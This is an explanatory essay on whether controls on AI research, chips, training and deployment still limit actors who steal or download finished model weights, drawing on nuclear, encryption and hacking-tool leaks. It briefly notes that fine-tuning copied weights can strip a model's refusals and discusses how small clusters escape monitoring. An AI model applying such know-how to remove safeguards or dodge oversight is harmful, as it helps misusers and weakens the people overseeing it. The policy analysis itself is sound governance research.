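# Do controls on the stages of AI development still work once finished models can be stolen or released?

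## What are the stages of AI development, and what is controlled at each?

Companies build an AI system such as a chatbot in four stages. Researchers work out a method (research), someone fills a data centre with specialised chips (infrastructure), engineers run those chips for weeks or months to produce a model (production, or training), and the developer lets customers use it (deployment). Governments and laboratories worry that some of these systems could help people make weapons or break into computer networks, and many of their attempts to keep such abilities out of the wrong hands restrict one of these stages. The policy of keeping a capability from spreading to more actors is called nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control. Restrictions that apply to separate stages are called stage-wise controls. Those on research, infrastructure and training are also called upstream controls,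 because they act before a finished model exists.

There is no official list of stages. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) follows a single model through design, training, enhancement and deployment. Policy has to start earlier, because the chips and data centers must exist before anyone can train a model.

### Research

Research produces ideas, such as better network designs, better choices of training data, or ways to get the same result with less computing. Its output can be a paper, code, or knowledge that engineers take with them when they change jobs.

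The typical control is a limit on publication, and so far most are voluntary or commercial. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* offers six recommendations for publishing new work while reducing the harm it might do. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a press report of a six-month embargo on "strategic" generative AI papers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports former researchers' complaint that the secrecy serves Google's market position.

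A compulsory version exists only as a proposal. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 mechanisms that could help governments check compliance with an international ban on frontier research, meaning research that would advance the most capable models. Inspectors might, for instance, review papers before publication and require laboratories to register their research plans in advance. Some research would be hard to detect because it needs little equipment. Scher cites an investigation of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, which found that about half of them took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Still, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a researcher who wants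 to be sure needs more chips and becomes easier to notice.

### Infrastructure

A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips, fast links between them, a building and a great deal of electricity. Together these supply compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

The supply chain for AI chips has several chokepoints, which are essential steps that only a few suppliers control. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia held over 90 per cent of the market for the design of data-centre graphics processors in 2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relied on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

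Chip export controls work through those chokepoints. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment and software for making them. It revised the rules a year later. Chips suit this kind of control because, like enriched uranium, they are an excludable input, meaning that whoever holds them can deny them to others. They are also hard to hide in quantity, since a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

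### Production

Production means training. A model starts as a very large network of more or less random numbers. Software feeds it text, has it predict the next word, measures the error and adjusts the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better, repeating this an enormous number of times. These numbers are the model's weights, which RAND, the American policy research institute, defines as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone with the weights and the accompanying code can run the model without the training data or the training cluster. A model is finished once training is complete and people could copy and use its weights.

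Training frontier models is increasingly expensive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the training run cost $50,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. Costs have risen because training uses more compute. The amount used for notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010 to 2023, a total increase by a factor of about 350 million.

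Developers usually fine-tune the resulting model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original training run. Anyone else who has the weights can also do it, including someone who wants to remove those refusals.

Controls at this stage typically apply once training uses more than a set amount of computation. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023, a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the US government and share the results of its safety tests, but it did not need permission to train. When Sastry and colleagues wrote a few months later, no publicly known model had reached that threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Stricter proposals would require a developer to obtain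 a licence before a large training run. Critics expect licensing to protect incumbents, who can afford the paperwork and may gain influence over the regulator.

### Deployment

Inference is running a trained model to get outputs from it. Most leading commercial models run on machines that the developer owns or rents. A user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on those machines. This arrangement, called structured access, lets the developer control use by asking customers who they are, blocking some requests, and closing accounts.

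A company can also decline to release a model at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports safety worries about unreleased models inside two of the leading laboratories. But a withheld model is still a finished model, with weights stored on the company's disks, and a thief who reached them would have a model that was never available to customers.

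In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights, and anyone may download them, run them on their own machine and fine-tune them. The developer cannot cut off a user by closing an account. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that when a model runs on a private machine with no network supervisor, there is no shared point at which anyone could monitor its use.

### Why a copy costs almost nothing

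Developing an AI model requires expensive research, chips and training, but the result is a set of numbers that computers can copy perfectly at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues therefore class trained models with data and algorithms as goods that people can share without using them up, whereas a chip that is busy with one person's job cannot do another's. Retrieving a leaked model is close to hopeless. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 3* observes that people can store it offline on any number of devices, so tracing its spread might be practically impossible.

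Running a copy of a model does take hardware, though much less than training it did. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that training clusters grow from about 1,000 H100s for one generation of frontier model to 100,000 or more for later ones. Sastry and colleagues guess that a single copy of the trained model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". If a frontier training run takes between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, that is several hundred to a few thousand times fewer. Some capable models need even less. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), one Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters.

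Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it to answer a few questions, but the gap is much narrower for someone who wants to run a national industry on the model. A company that serves millions of people needs thousands of chips for inference alone, and most of the world's AI compute already goes to running models.

### Two ways to sort the controls

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) classifies controls by the stage at which they act (a technology's development, its proliferation to others, or its deployment) and by who enforces them.

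| When the control acts | Professions and firms | National governments | International bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Professional limits on research, with ostracism for offenders | Caps on the technology, backed by domestic law and export controls | An agency that inspects development, on the model of nuclear inspectors |
| Proliferation | Publication norms | Agreements not to spread the technology, including export controls | A single international project that holds a monopoly |
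| Deployment | Voluntary best practice | Legal standards for use, such as the EU's AI Act | Binding international rules on use |

Emery-Xu and colleagues see early intervention as a form of defence in depth, the military idea of placing several lines of defence behind one another. A government that acts during development and fails can try again later, but it has only one chance if it waits for deployment. Training a system also takes vastly more computing power than running it, so far fewer actors could build one than run one, and a regulator would rather watch the smaller group. However, the earlier a government regulates, the less it knows about the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect the people who think AI most dangerous to want the earliest controls.

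Defence in depth works when an attacker has to get past every control. Someone who acquires a finished model bypasses the first few. The grid does not show this clearly, because theft, purchase and free download are all in its middle row.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) divide nonproliferation into three branches according to what needs guarding. Compute security means knowing where high-end chips are and stopping smugglers, by tracking shipments and inventories and perhaps by building location checks into the hardware. Information security protects model weights from thieves, so the theft of a finished model has its own category. AI security covers the safeguards that stop people from misusing a model. All three branches are meant for terrorists and other rogue actors, while for rival superpowers they rely on deterrence.

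Neither scheme has an obvious place for a developer that deliberately releases its weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers this case by listing limits on open release alongside weight security, structured access and the prevention of training.

### Whom the controls are meant to stop, and in what sense

The phrase "keeping AI out of the wrong hands" covers actors with very little in common. A rival state has intelligence services, money and its own data centres, some of which it may be able to hide. It can steal model weights, or train its own model if it gets the chips. A company in a rival state usually has customers to serve, so one working copy is of limited use to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that firms are also exposed to domestic and foreign law in a way that states are not, and even a country with little or no AI industry can fine a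 multinational.

Criminal and terrorist groups care less about penalties and are hard to monitor. They may need the model to work only once. An individual has perhaps one good computer, is unlikely to be able to steal a model from a laboratory, and will mostly depend on models that others have released or leaked.

Controls also differ in whether they aim for denial, where an actor never gets a capability, or delay, where the actor gets it later. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that export controls and cloud access rules cause delay and may not contain anything permanently. In his economic model, each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls as hardware improves and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring even when the policy stays the same.

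Limiting scale is a more modest aim, in which the actor has the model but too few chips to run many copies or serve many users. The last aim, detection, is to find out in time to respond. This is plausible for a large training run because it uses so much power. For inference, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out the much harder requirement that monitors cover every instance of the model, which may be possible only while the weights stay in a few known buildings. Even for data centres, nobody has settled whether monitoring should begin at 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100 equivalents.

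A control can fail at one of these aims and still serve another. A lock that a burglar can pick in ten minutes doesn't deny him entry, but it is still worth having in a house with an alarm because it gives someone time to respond.

Once someone has stolen or downloaded a finished model, can any of the controls on research, chips, training and deployment still deny, delay, limit or detect its use? Does the answer depend on whether the holder is a state, a company, a criminal group or one person with a computer?

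## Why would a copied model defeat the earlier controls?

Suppose a government does everything it can upstream. It restricts the export of chips, watches the large data centres and licenses big training runs. Then someone it wanted to keep away from advanced AI gets hold of a model that another developer has already trained. The reasoning that makes the government's earlier work irrelevant to that person can go by the name of the bypass argument:

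1. Upstream controls work by making a model hard to build.
2. A copy of a finished model gives its holder most of what building one would have given.
3. People can obtain copies, by theft or because a developer publishes the weights.
4. Running a copy takes far less than building a model.
5. So upstream controls do not stop an actor who can copy.

This conclusion applies only to actors who can copy a model, and it leaves open how many there are. Upstream controls may still be useful against everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang seem to accept a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), since they would guard weights as well as chips, which would be unnecessary if controlling chips were enough.

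### How good are the premises?

The bypass argument matters most where upstream controls make models hard to build, because controls that don't do this would fail even if nobody stole a model. There is some evidence that the controls work. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, puts the American lead over Chinese frontier models at about seven months on average since 2023. It attributes the lead partly to compute, since the United States controls about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI capacity and China 14 per cent. But American companies might have led without export controls, and nobody can observe how fast Chinese developers would have moved with all the chips they wanted.

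Other evidence, however, suggests that chip controls can fail before a model is ever copied. Gupta (2024) describes a language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on Nvidia's H20, a chip that complied with the American rules of the time and had more memory than the common version of the H100. Tencent then published the weights, so the controls also failed to keep the model from everyone else. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Some dangerous models may not need many chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did. They think similar tools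 could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons.

Whether a copied model is nearly as good as the ability to build one depends on what its holder wants to do next. RAND calls weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they embody its spending on data, algorithms and compute. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reports RAND's conclusion that an attacker could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the original cost. The holder can also fine-tune the copy, and NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, expects the cost gap between fine-tuning and training a new model to keep growing. Since fine-tuning can remove refusals, a copy may even be better for misuse than an account with the developer.

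A copied model does not include the knowledge of how to make the next one. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, that stolen weights reveal a model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. Banerjee also doubts that the weights would sell for much. Another state might pay $100 million or more, but it has less reason to if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. This is one person's reasoning, and the post offers no cases to support it. Better evidence would come from following developers who started with other people's weights, to see whether they later trained competitive models of their own or just waited for the next release.

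The evidence on whether people can obtain copies comes from break-ins, tests of the laboratories' security, and how soon developers publish comparable models. Because one successful theft is enough, the security of a typical laboratory matters less than that of the most careless one with a good enough model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that ordinary training puts many copies of the weights on different chips and saves numerous intermediate versions. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) includes the theft of a powerful model by a foreign actor among its three emergency scenarios for the US government, and warns that such a loss could seriously weaken the government's ability to respond.

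Barnett thinks that "only a few" processors are needed to run the copy, fewer than the few dozen that Sastry and colleagues guessed. Either number is low enough to support the bypass argument. The argument would be weaker if good results required a lot of computing for every question. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) considers a future in which developers improve their models mainly by using more computing per question. If each task took a hundred times more inference, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies, and a thief would have to pay for that computing like everyone else.

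### Two routes to the same model

Some invented numbers show how the routes combine. Imagine an actor that has to get past controls on research, infrastructure, training and deployment to build a model and put it to use. It gets past each with probability 0.5, so its chance of building is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.06. It also has a 0.3 chance of obtaining a copy. Write *b* for the chance of building and *c* for the chance of copying. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

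P = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *c*)

which comes to about 0.34. (A builder who needs no customers could skip deployment. That would raise the chance of building to about 0.13 and P to 0.39.)

Suppose the government can make one improvement. If it halves the actor's chance of getting through one upstream stage, *b* falls to 0.03 and P falls only to 0.32. If it halves the chance of copying instead, P falls to 0.20. Even perfect upstream controls, which would bring *b* to zero, would leave P at 0.30. Stronger upstream controls gain little here because the actor was already very unlikely to build a model.

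So far, anyone who has a copy can run it. Suppose instead that running it takes chips, and that an actor who cannot get chips for training cannot get any for inference either. Let *k* be the chance of getting chips, and *b′* the chance of passing the other three stages, which is 0.125. Then

P = *k* × [1 − (1 − *b′*)(1 − *c*)]

and chips act on both routes, because *k* multiplies everything.

| What the government does | Chance of use if copies need no scarce chips | Chance of use if copies need the same chips as training |
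|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Halves the chance of passing research | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Halves the chance of getting chips | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Halves the chance of copying | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Chip controls are a poor choice in the middle column but the best one in the right column. The real world is somewhere between the two, probably closer to the middle column because a copy needs so few chips. If the actor has a 0.9 chance of getting those few chips and still has a 0.5 chance of getting a whole training cluster, P is 0.31. A control that halves only the chance of getting the cluster lowers P to 0.29, while one that halves both chances lowers it to 0.16.

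Whether a copied model defeats the earlier controls depends on how small a cluster the government can find or deny to the model's holder. A rule for clusters of ten thousand chips doesn't cover a dozen chips in an office. Barnett concludes that containing a dangerous model would mean gathering up and monitoring even the small clusters able to run it, which may be prohibitively difficult. Some uses require more than a dozen chips. Scher notes that, under most plausible rules, anyone who wanted to use AI to automate banned research would need both capable weights and unmonitored chips. An inspector who finds the chips can stop such a project even if the weights have already been stolen or released.

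### What is a delay worth?

Many defenders of export controls say that the controls gain time. An actor has a model as soon as it builds one or obtains a copy. Suppose a country would need two years to build a certain model, and export controls add three. If no copy ever appears, the controls delay the country by the full three years. If someone publishes an equivalent open-weight model after six months, the country has it then with or without the controls, so the controls cause no delay. If the open model takes four years to appear, the controls delay the country by two years.

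Nobody knows in advance when a model will leak, so one can also average over the possible dates. Suppose the chance of a first copy appearing is the same each month until one does. If the average wait is one year, the three-year delay is worth only six or seven weeks. If the average wait is five years, the delay is worth about eighteen months. These numbers are again invented. The same export control can be nearly worthless or quite valuable depending on how soon other developers lose or publish an equivalent model, which the control doesn't regulate.

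Delays of this kind wear off even when nobody copies anything. Pilz and colleagues model the performance of an AI system as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on computing for training, *f*ₕ converts money into computation, and *f*ₐ converts computation into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better methods improve *f*ₐ. This has two effects. The money needed for a given performance falls, which they call the access effect, and the performance available for a given sum rises, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

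They then describe how three kinds of developer gain an unspecified dangerous ability, "Capability X". The developer with the most money gains it first, a company with a moderate budget gains it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. They call the time between the ability's discovery and its acquisition by malicious actors the critical period, during which governments can prepare defences. Chip controls can lengthen this period by making computation scarcer or more expensive for the actors who would gain the ability last.

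In the simple version of their framework, Pilz and colleagues assume that everyone can use only the AI models they train themselves. They later drop this assumption and name publishing weights and industrial espionage as ways to avoid the cost of training. Either can end the critical period in a day for anyone able to run the model.

### Building and copying are connected

The two-route calculation kept the chance of copying at 0.3 whatever happened at the earlier stages of development. This is its weakest assumption, because somebody has to build a model before anyone else can copy it.

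Suppose that ten developers have a model good enough for the actor's purpose, and that each has a 3.5 per cent chance of losing or publishing it in a form the actor can use. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one developer does so is about 0.3, as in the example. If chip controls or licensing had kept five of the ten from building such a model, the chance of copying would be 0.16, and P would be 0.22 instead of 0.34. Directly halving the chance of copying would lower P only slightly more. Upstream controls can therefore work against copiers, provided they apply to the developers whom the copiers depend on.

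Real developers are less alike than this. A company that plans to publish its weights contributes far more than 3.5 per cent, and a rule that removed nine careful companies but left that one would achieve very little. Controls on exports to China don't stop an American company from publishing its weights, nor would a licensing law in the United States stop a Chinese company.

A government can also require protection against copying as part of an upstream control. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system modelled on aircraft certification, in which a developer may not start a large training run until the regulator has authorised it and verified the agreed security measures. The proposal extends regulation from early development to the period after deployment, partly to protect against theft. A training licence that requires security measures acts on *c* as well as *b*.

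Theft can also make building easier. In a separate report on algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how that improve AI systems), RAND finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Someone who stole those insights could skip years of the work behind that progress. Banerjee suspects that a thief good enough to take the weights has probably taken many of the methods too. One break-in could then supply both a finished model and a way to train its successor with less compute, and controls on chips would have to hold back a better-informed builder.

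### A copy gets old

A copied model stays the same unless its holder can improve it, while its original developer goes on to train a new one. At the rate RAND found, training an equivalent model would take only an eighth as much compute after two years. The compute needed could fall much faster, since Barnett cites estimates of yearly efficiency gains from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Within a few years, many developers may be able to train an equivalent themselves.

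Whether this matters depends on what the actor wants. An actor competing with the leading developers wants the newest model. An old copy loses value to it as the leaders advance, so it has to keep copying or learn to build its own models. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to keep their advantage as older abilities spread, because the improvements that help small developers also help large ones. Even a slight lead can be worth a lot where gains come only from beating an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit.

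Other actors need one fixed ability, such as enough skill to get a particular weapon to work. A copy that has this ability today will still have it in ten years, however far the frontier has moved. The copy may become less useful for computer crime, though, because defenders with better models can find and repair software flaws before criminals exploit them with weaker ones. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where they think a very capable protein predictor might still not be enough to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one.

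In one important case, a copy helps its holder keep up with the frontier. Banerjee imagines the theft of an unreleased model that makes its developer's AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could use it to speed up its own research and perhaps overtake the leader. The copy would supply some of the research ability that stolen weights normally don't provide, but the country would still need chips to run the model and test research ideas.

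### Which actors does the argument cover?

Upstream controls keep much of their value against a rival state that wants to stay level with the leaders. They can't be relied on to deny the state any particular model, because it may well be able to steal it. But a stolen model becomes outdated, and a state that wants to use AI throughout its economy and armed forces needs many chips even if it has stolen the weights. The remaining concern from the bypass argument is that stealing a model that speeds up research could undo years of delay. Chip controls will hardly affect the same state if it wants a model for a single act of sabotage, because it already has the computers to run one copy.

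A company in that state would run the model for many customers, and Ord argues that theft becomes much less attractive if inference makes up most of the total cost. A company selling a stolen model could also be detected. Banerjee suggests that the original developer could train the model to respond to a secret phrase, then test the phrase on the suspicious service. An open-weight model is safer for the company because it can use the model legally, and in that case the upstream controls have failed to keep the model from the company. A shortage of chips would still limit how many customers it could serve.

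The bypass argument applies most strongly to criminal and terrorist groups, which don't have to care how old the copy is or what it would cost to serve millions of people. Ord adds that heavier use of inference could make this worse. A group willing to use a lot of computing power on a few questions could get the performance it needs from a weaker model, so more of the available models would be good enough. Once such a group has a suitable copy, controls on research and training can no longer help stop it, though they could have helped earlier by reducing the number of developers who had such a model.

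One person with a computer could not train a frontier model, so a rule that makes training three years slower does not directly affect that person. The risk from that person depends on whether some developer publishes a model that has the dangerous ability and fits on the computer. Upstream controls protect against this person only if they stop or delay that developer.

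## What do nuclear weapons, encryption and cyber tools show about controls of this kind?

Governments have tried before to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, and in several cases somebody stole or published what they were guarding. Writers on AI policy most often compare AI to nuclear weapons. Encryption software and hacking tools are closer to AI models in one respect, because they are also files.

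### How nuclear controls work at each stage

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Uranium ore is fairly common, but less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of linked centrifuges. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium and extracting plutonium from spent fuel both take specialised plants that few countries have, so fissile material is an excludable input.

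Nuclear controls centre on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, in return for help with civil nuclear energy. Supplier countries restrict exports of sensitive materials and equipment, such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the nuclear material each state declares and check that none is missing, but they can fail to detect material a state hides. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention South Africa, which built nuclear weapons without being caught.

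Other controls cover the finished weapon. The NPT forbids the five nuclear powers it recognises from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone. Their armed forces guard the warheads, many of which have locks that require a code. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) notes that the United States shared this locking technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other's weapons were hard to misuse.

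### A design, a material and a finished weapon

Each of these can leak, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| What leaks | What the holder still needs for a usable bomb | Counterpart in AI | What the holder still needs for a usable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A design | Fissile material, precision parts and skilled engineers | Algorithms and training methods | Training chips, data and engineers |
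| Fissile material | A design and the skill to build from it | Chips | Methods, data and engineers |
| A finished weapon | A means of delivery and the code for any lock | Weights | Far fewer chips than training took |

The analogy between fissile material and chips is the weakest. Uranium becomes part of the bomb, but chips are only used to produce the weights, so they are more like centrifuges. If inspectors seize a training cluster the day after training ends, the model still exists.

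Weights also differ from a warhead in that they can be copied as easily as a blueprint, though both are finished products. A stolen warhead is a single weapon, its owner can see that it is gone, and it can be used only once. No theft of a working nuclear weapon is publicly known, so nuclear history provides no direct test of the leak that matters most for AI, that of a finished model.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She finds that the analogy gives researchers concepts for thinking about rivalry and examples of policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. These uses don't require the two technologies to be much alike, but copying a nuclear policy directly into AI does. Many of the works doubt that such copying would succeed, because software is hard to monitor and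 private companies lead its development. Her selection leans towards people who find the comparison useful, since she left out works that discuss it without studying a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. There is also only one nuclear history, so researchers can't observe what would have happened under different controls.

### What A. Q. Khan's customers still had to obtain

The best-known theft of nuclear designs began in May 1972, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company developing centrifuges for civil power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout*, he was supposed to see only material marked confidential, but over three and a half years he got access to top-secret files. Secrecy rules were already in place. An archive's history of the affair, *Part 1*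 (2021), notes that the United States had pressed the Dutch and others to classify centrifuge technology in the 1960s, partly because it feared a foreigner might see the designs.

Khan returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with stolen centrifuge designs and founded a laboratory at Kahuta the next year, according to the Nuclear Museum. The designs were for making bomb material, so in AI terms he had stolen training methods, not a finished model. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes how Pakistan, lacking the expertise and technology, organised a network to buy what it needed. The Wisconsin Project's *Pakistan the path to high enriched uranium* lists the steps: mining and milling ore, converting it to gas, and enriching the gas in centrifuges built with imports from Western Europe.

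*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports Khan's account that his laboratory first enriched uranium in April 1978 and reached 90 per cent by early 1983, and that he told Pakistan's president in December 1984 that a weapon was ready. If that account is right, Pakistan took nine years to get from stolen designs to a bomb, with trained engineers, government money and access to European suppliers.

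The Dutch courts could not undo the theft. A court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that prosecutors then dropped the case, partly because they could not obtain any of the documents he had taken.

Khan later sold what he had. Treverton and Arms, in *The father of Iran’s nuclear programme*, name Iran as his first customer. In 1987 he offered Iran centrifuge designs and a starter kit of parts for $3 million. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* lists blueprints for a crude bomb among the items he later put up for sale. The most detailed record, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), concerns Libya, which gave up its weapons programme in December 2003 and let inspectors in.

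Libya had plenty of raw uranium, having imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate by 1981. Khan offered it centrifuge technology in January 1984, but a Libyan official declined because the industrial demands were too great. Between 1989 and 1991 Libya bought information on a basic centrifuge and thought it had overpaid. In 1997 Khan's network delivered 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. Libya got one machine to work by October 2000, and by April 2002 it had three groups of centrifuges under construction, none complete.

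Libya also ordered 10,000 centrifuges of a better type. Large numbers of parts arrived from December 2002, but without the rotating components, so they did not make up a single complete machine. Around the start of 2002, the network supplied documents on how to design and build a bomb. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not have made the components, and Libya had produced no enriched uranium by the time the programme ended.

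Libya was an unusually weak customer, and Pakistan shows what a stronger one could do. In both countries, though, the slow part came after the designs had leaked, and it involved equipment that other governments had some chance of intercepting, though they did not catch all of it. Italy seized centrifuge parts from a ship bound for Libya in October 2003, but the search missed another container on the same ship, which inspectors learned about later, according to the Arms Control Association. Someone who steals a finished AI model skips this slow part and needs only the hardware to run it.

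### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. Officials generally allowed exports of mass-market software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each further bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in about eight days by trying possibilities on spare computers. The 128-bit keys available to American customers had far too many possible values to be found this way.

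In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program with strong encryption. It soon spread online and abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. Supporters also printed the program's code in books, which the export rules on encryption did not cover, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the software.

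The controls had more effect on companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with weaker encryption keys for foreign customers. The government loosened the rules at the end of 1996 and removed most of the remaining limits in 2000. But in 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that attackers could trick some browsers into using them.

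For several years, the controls kept strong encryption out of many ordinary products abroad, while anyone determined could download it. A government would want nearly the opposite from controls on dangerous AI, because criminals and spies are more determined than ordinary customers. But encryption was also easy to reinvent, because the mathematics was public and a competent programmer overseas could write a strong program without copying an American one. A frontier model is much harder to reproduce, so keeping its weights from leaking would achieve more than keeping PGP in the United States would have.

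### Intrusion software and the leak of 2017

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that coordinate export controls on weapons and on goods with both civil and military uses. In December 2013 its members added an entry on intrusion software, which gets past a computer's defences to extract data or take control. The entry covered the systems used to create, deliver and operate such software, and the technology for developing it.

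When the United States published a draft rule in 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence just to tell a foreign company about a flaw in its product. The government withdrew the draft and went back to the other members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The United States issued its rule in 2021, eight years after the original entry.

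The entry did let governments regulate companies that sold these systems openly. In 2016 Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that sold surveillance software to police and intelligence agencies. But intruders had already broken into the company in 2015 and published its code, and criminals were using one of its attack methods within days. A licence could regulate Hacking Team's sales, but it did not apply to people who downloaded the stolen files.

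A more damaging leak came in April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely believe the US National Security Agency had built. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to take over a computer across a network. Four weeks later, a program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. In June, another program, NotPetya, used EternalBlue, a second leaked tool and stolen passwords to wreck computers at companies around the world. The White House later put the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion.

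It took nine years to turn Khan's designs into a weapon, but attackers used EternalBlue within a month of the leak because it was already a working tool. Model weights are also ready to use. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya, so both attackers already had skilled programmers. The leak is therefore better evidence that a finished tool saves capable attackers time than that it makes novices capable.

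Microsoft had issued a fix for EternalBlue in March, a month before the leak, and computers with the fix resisted that method of attack. A researcher also slowed WannaCry by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran. A leaked exploit becomes less useful as people repair the flaw behind it, but repairing one flaw takes away only one of a general-purpose model's uses.

### Are chips like uranium?

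Kahn and Horowitz argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. They regard the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which can work only if its members control something outsiders can't get elsewhere. Chips are the closest equivalent, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them to China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms let developers use fewer. If open models slightly behind the leading ones are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, states also have less reason to stockpile controlled chips.

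Their other main argument is that even one old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas AI becomes useful gradually as it improves. Kahn and Horowitz allow that superintelligence might be an exception because it could give its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider this unproven. They conclude that export controls give a government limited time to extend its lead or win markets, but can't contain the technology.

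The argument about value supports controls more than its proponents suggest. If a slightly better model is slightly more useful, then a rival that has last year's model, or only enough chips to run a tenth as many copies, is at some disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts. A control on AI can therefore leak and still do some good, whereas a nuclear control that lets one bomb through has failed at most of its purpose. But a leaky control does much less good against an actor that needs one fixed ability, such as a terrorist group seeking help with a particular weapon.

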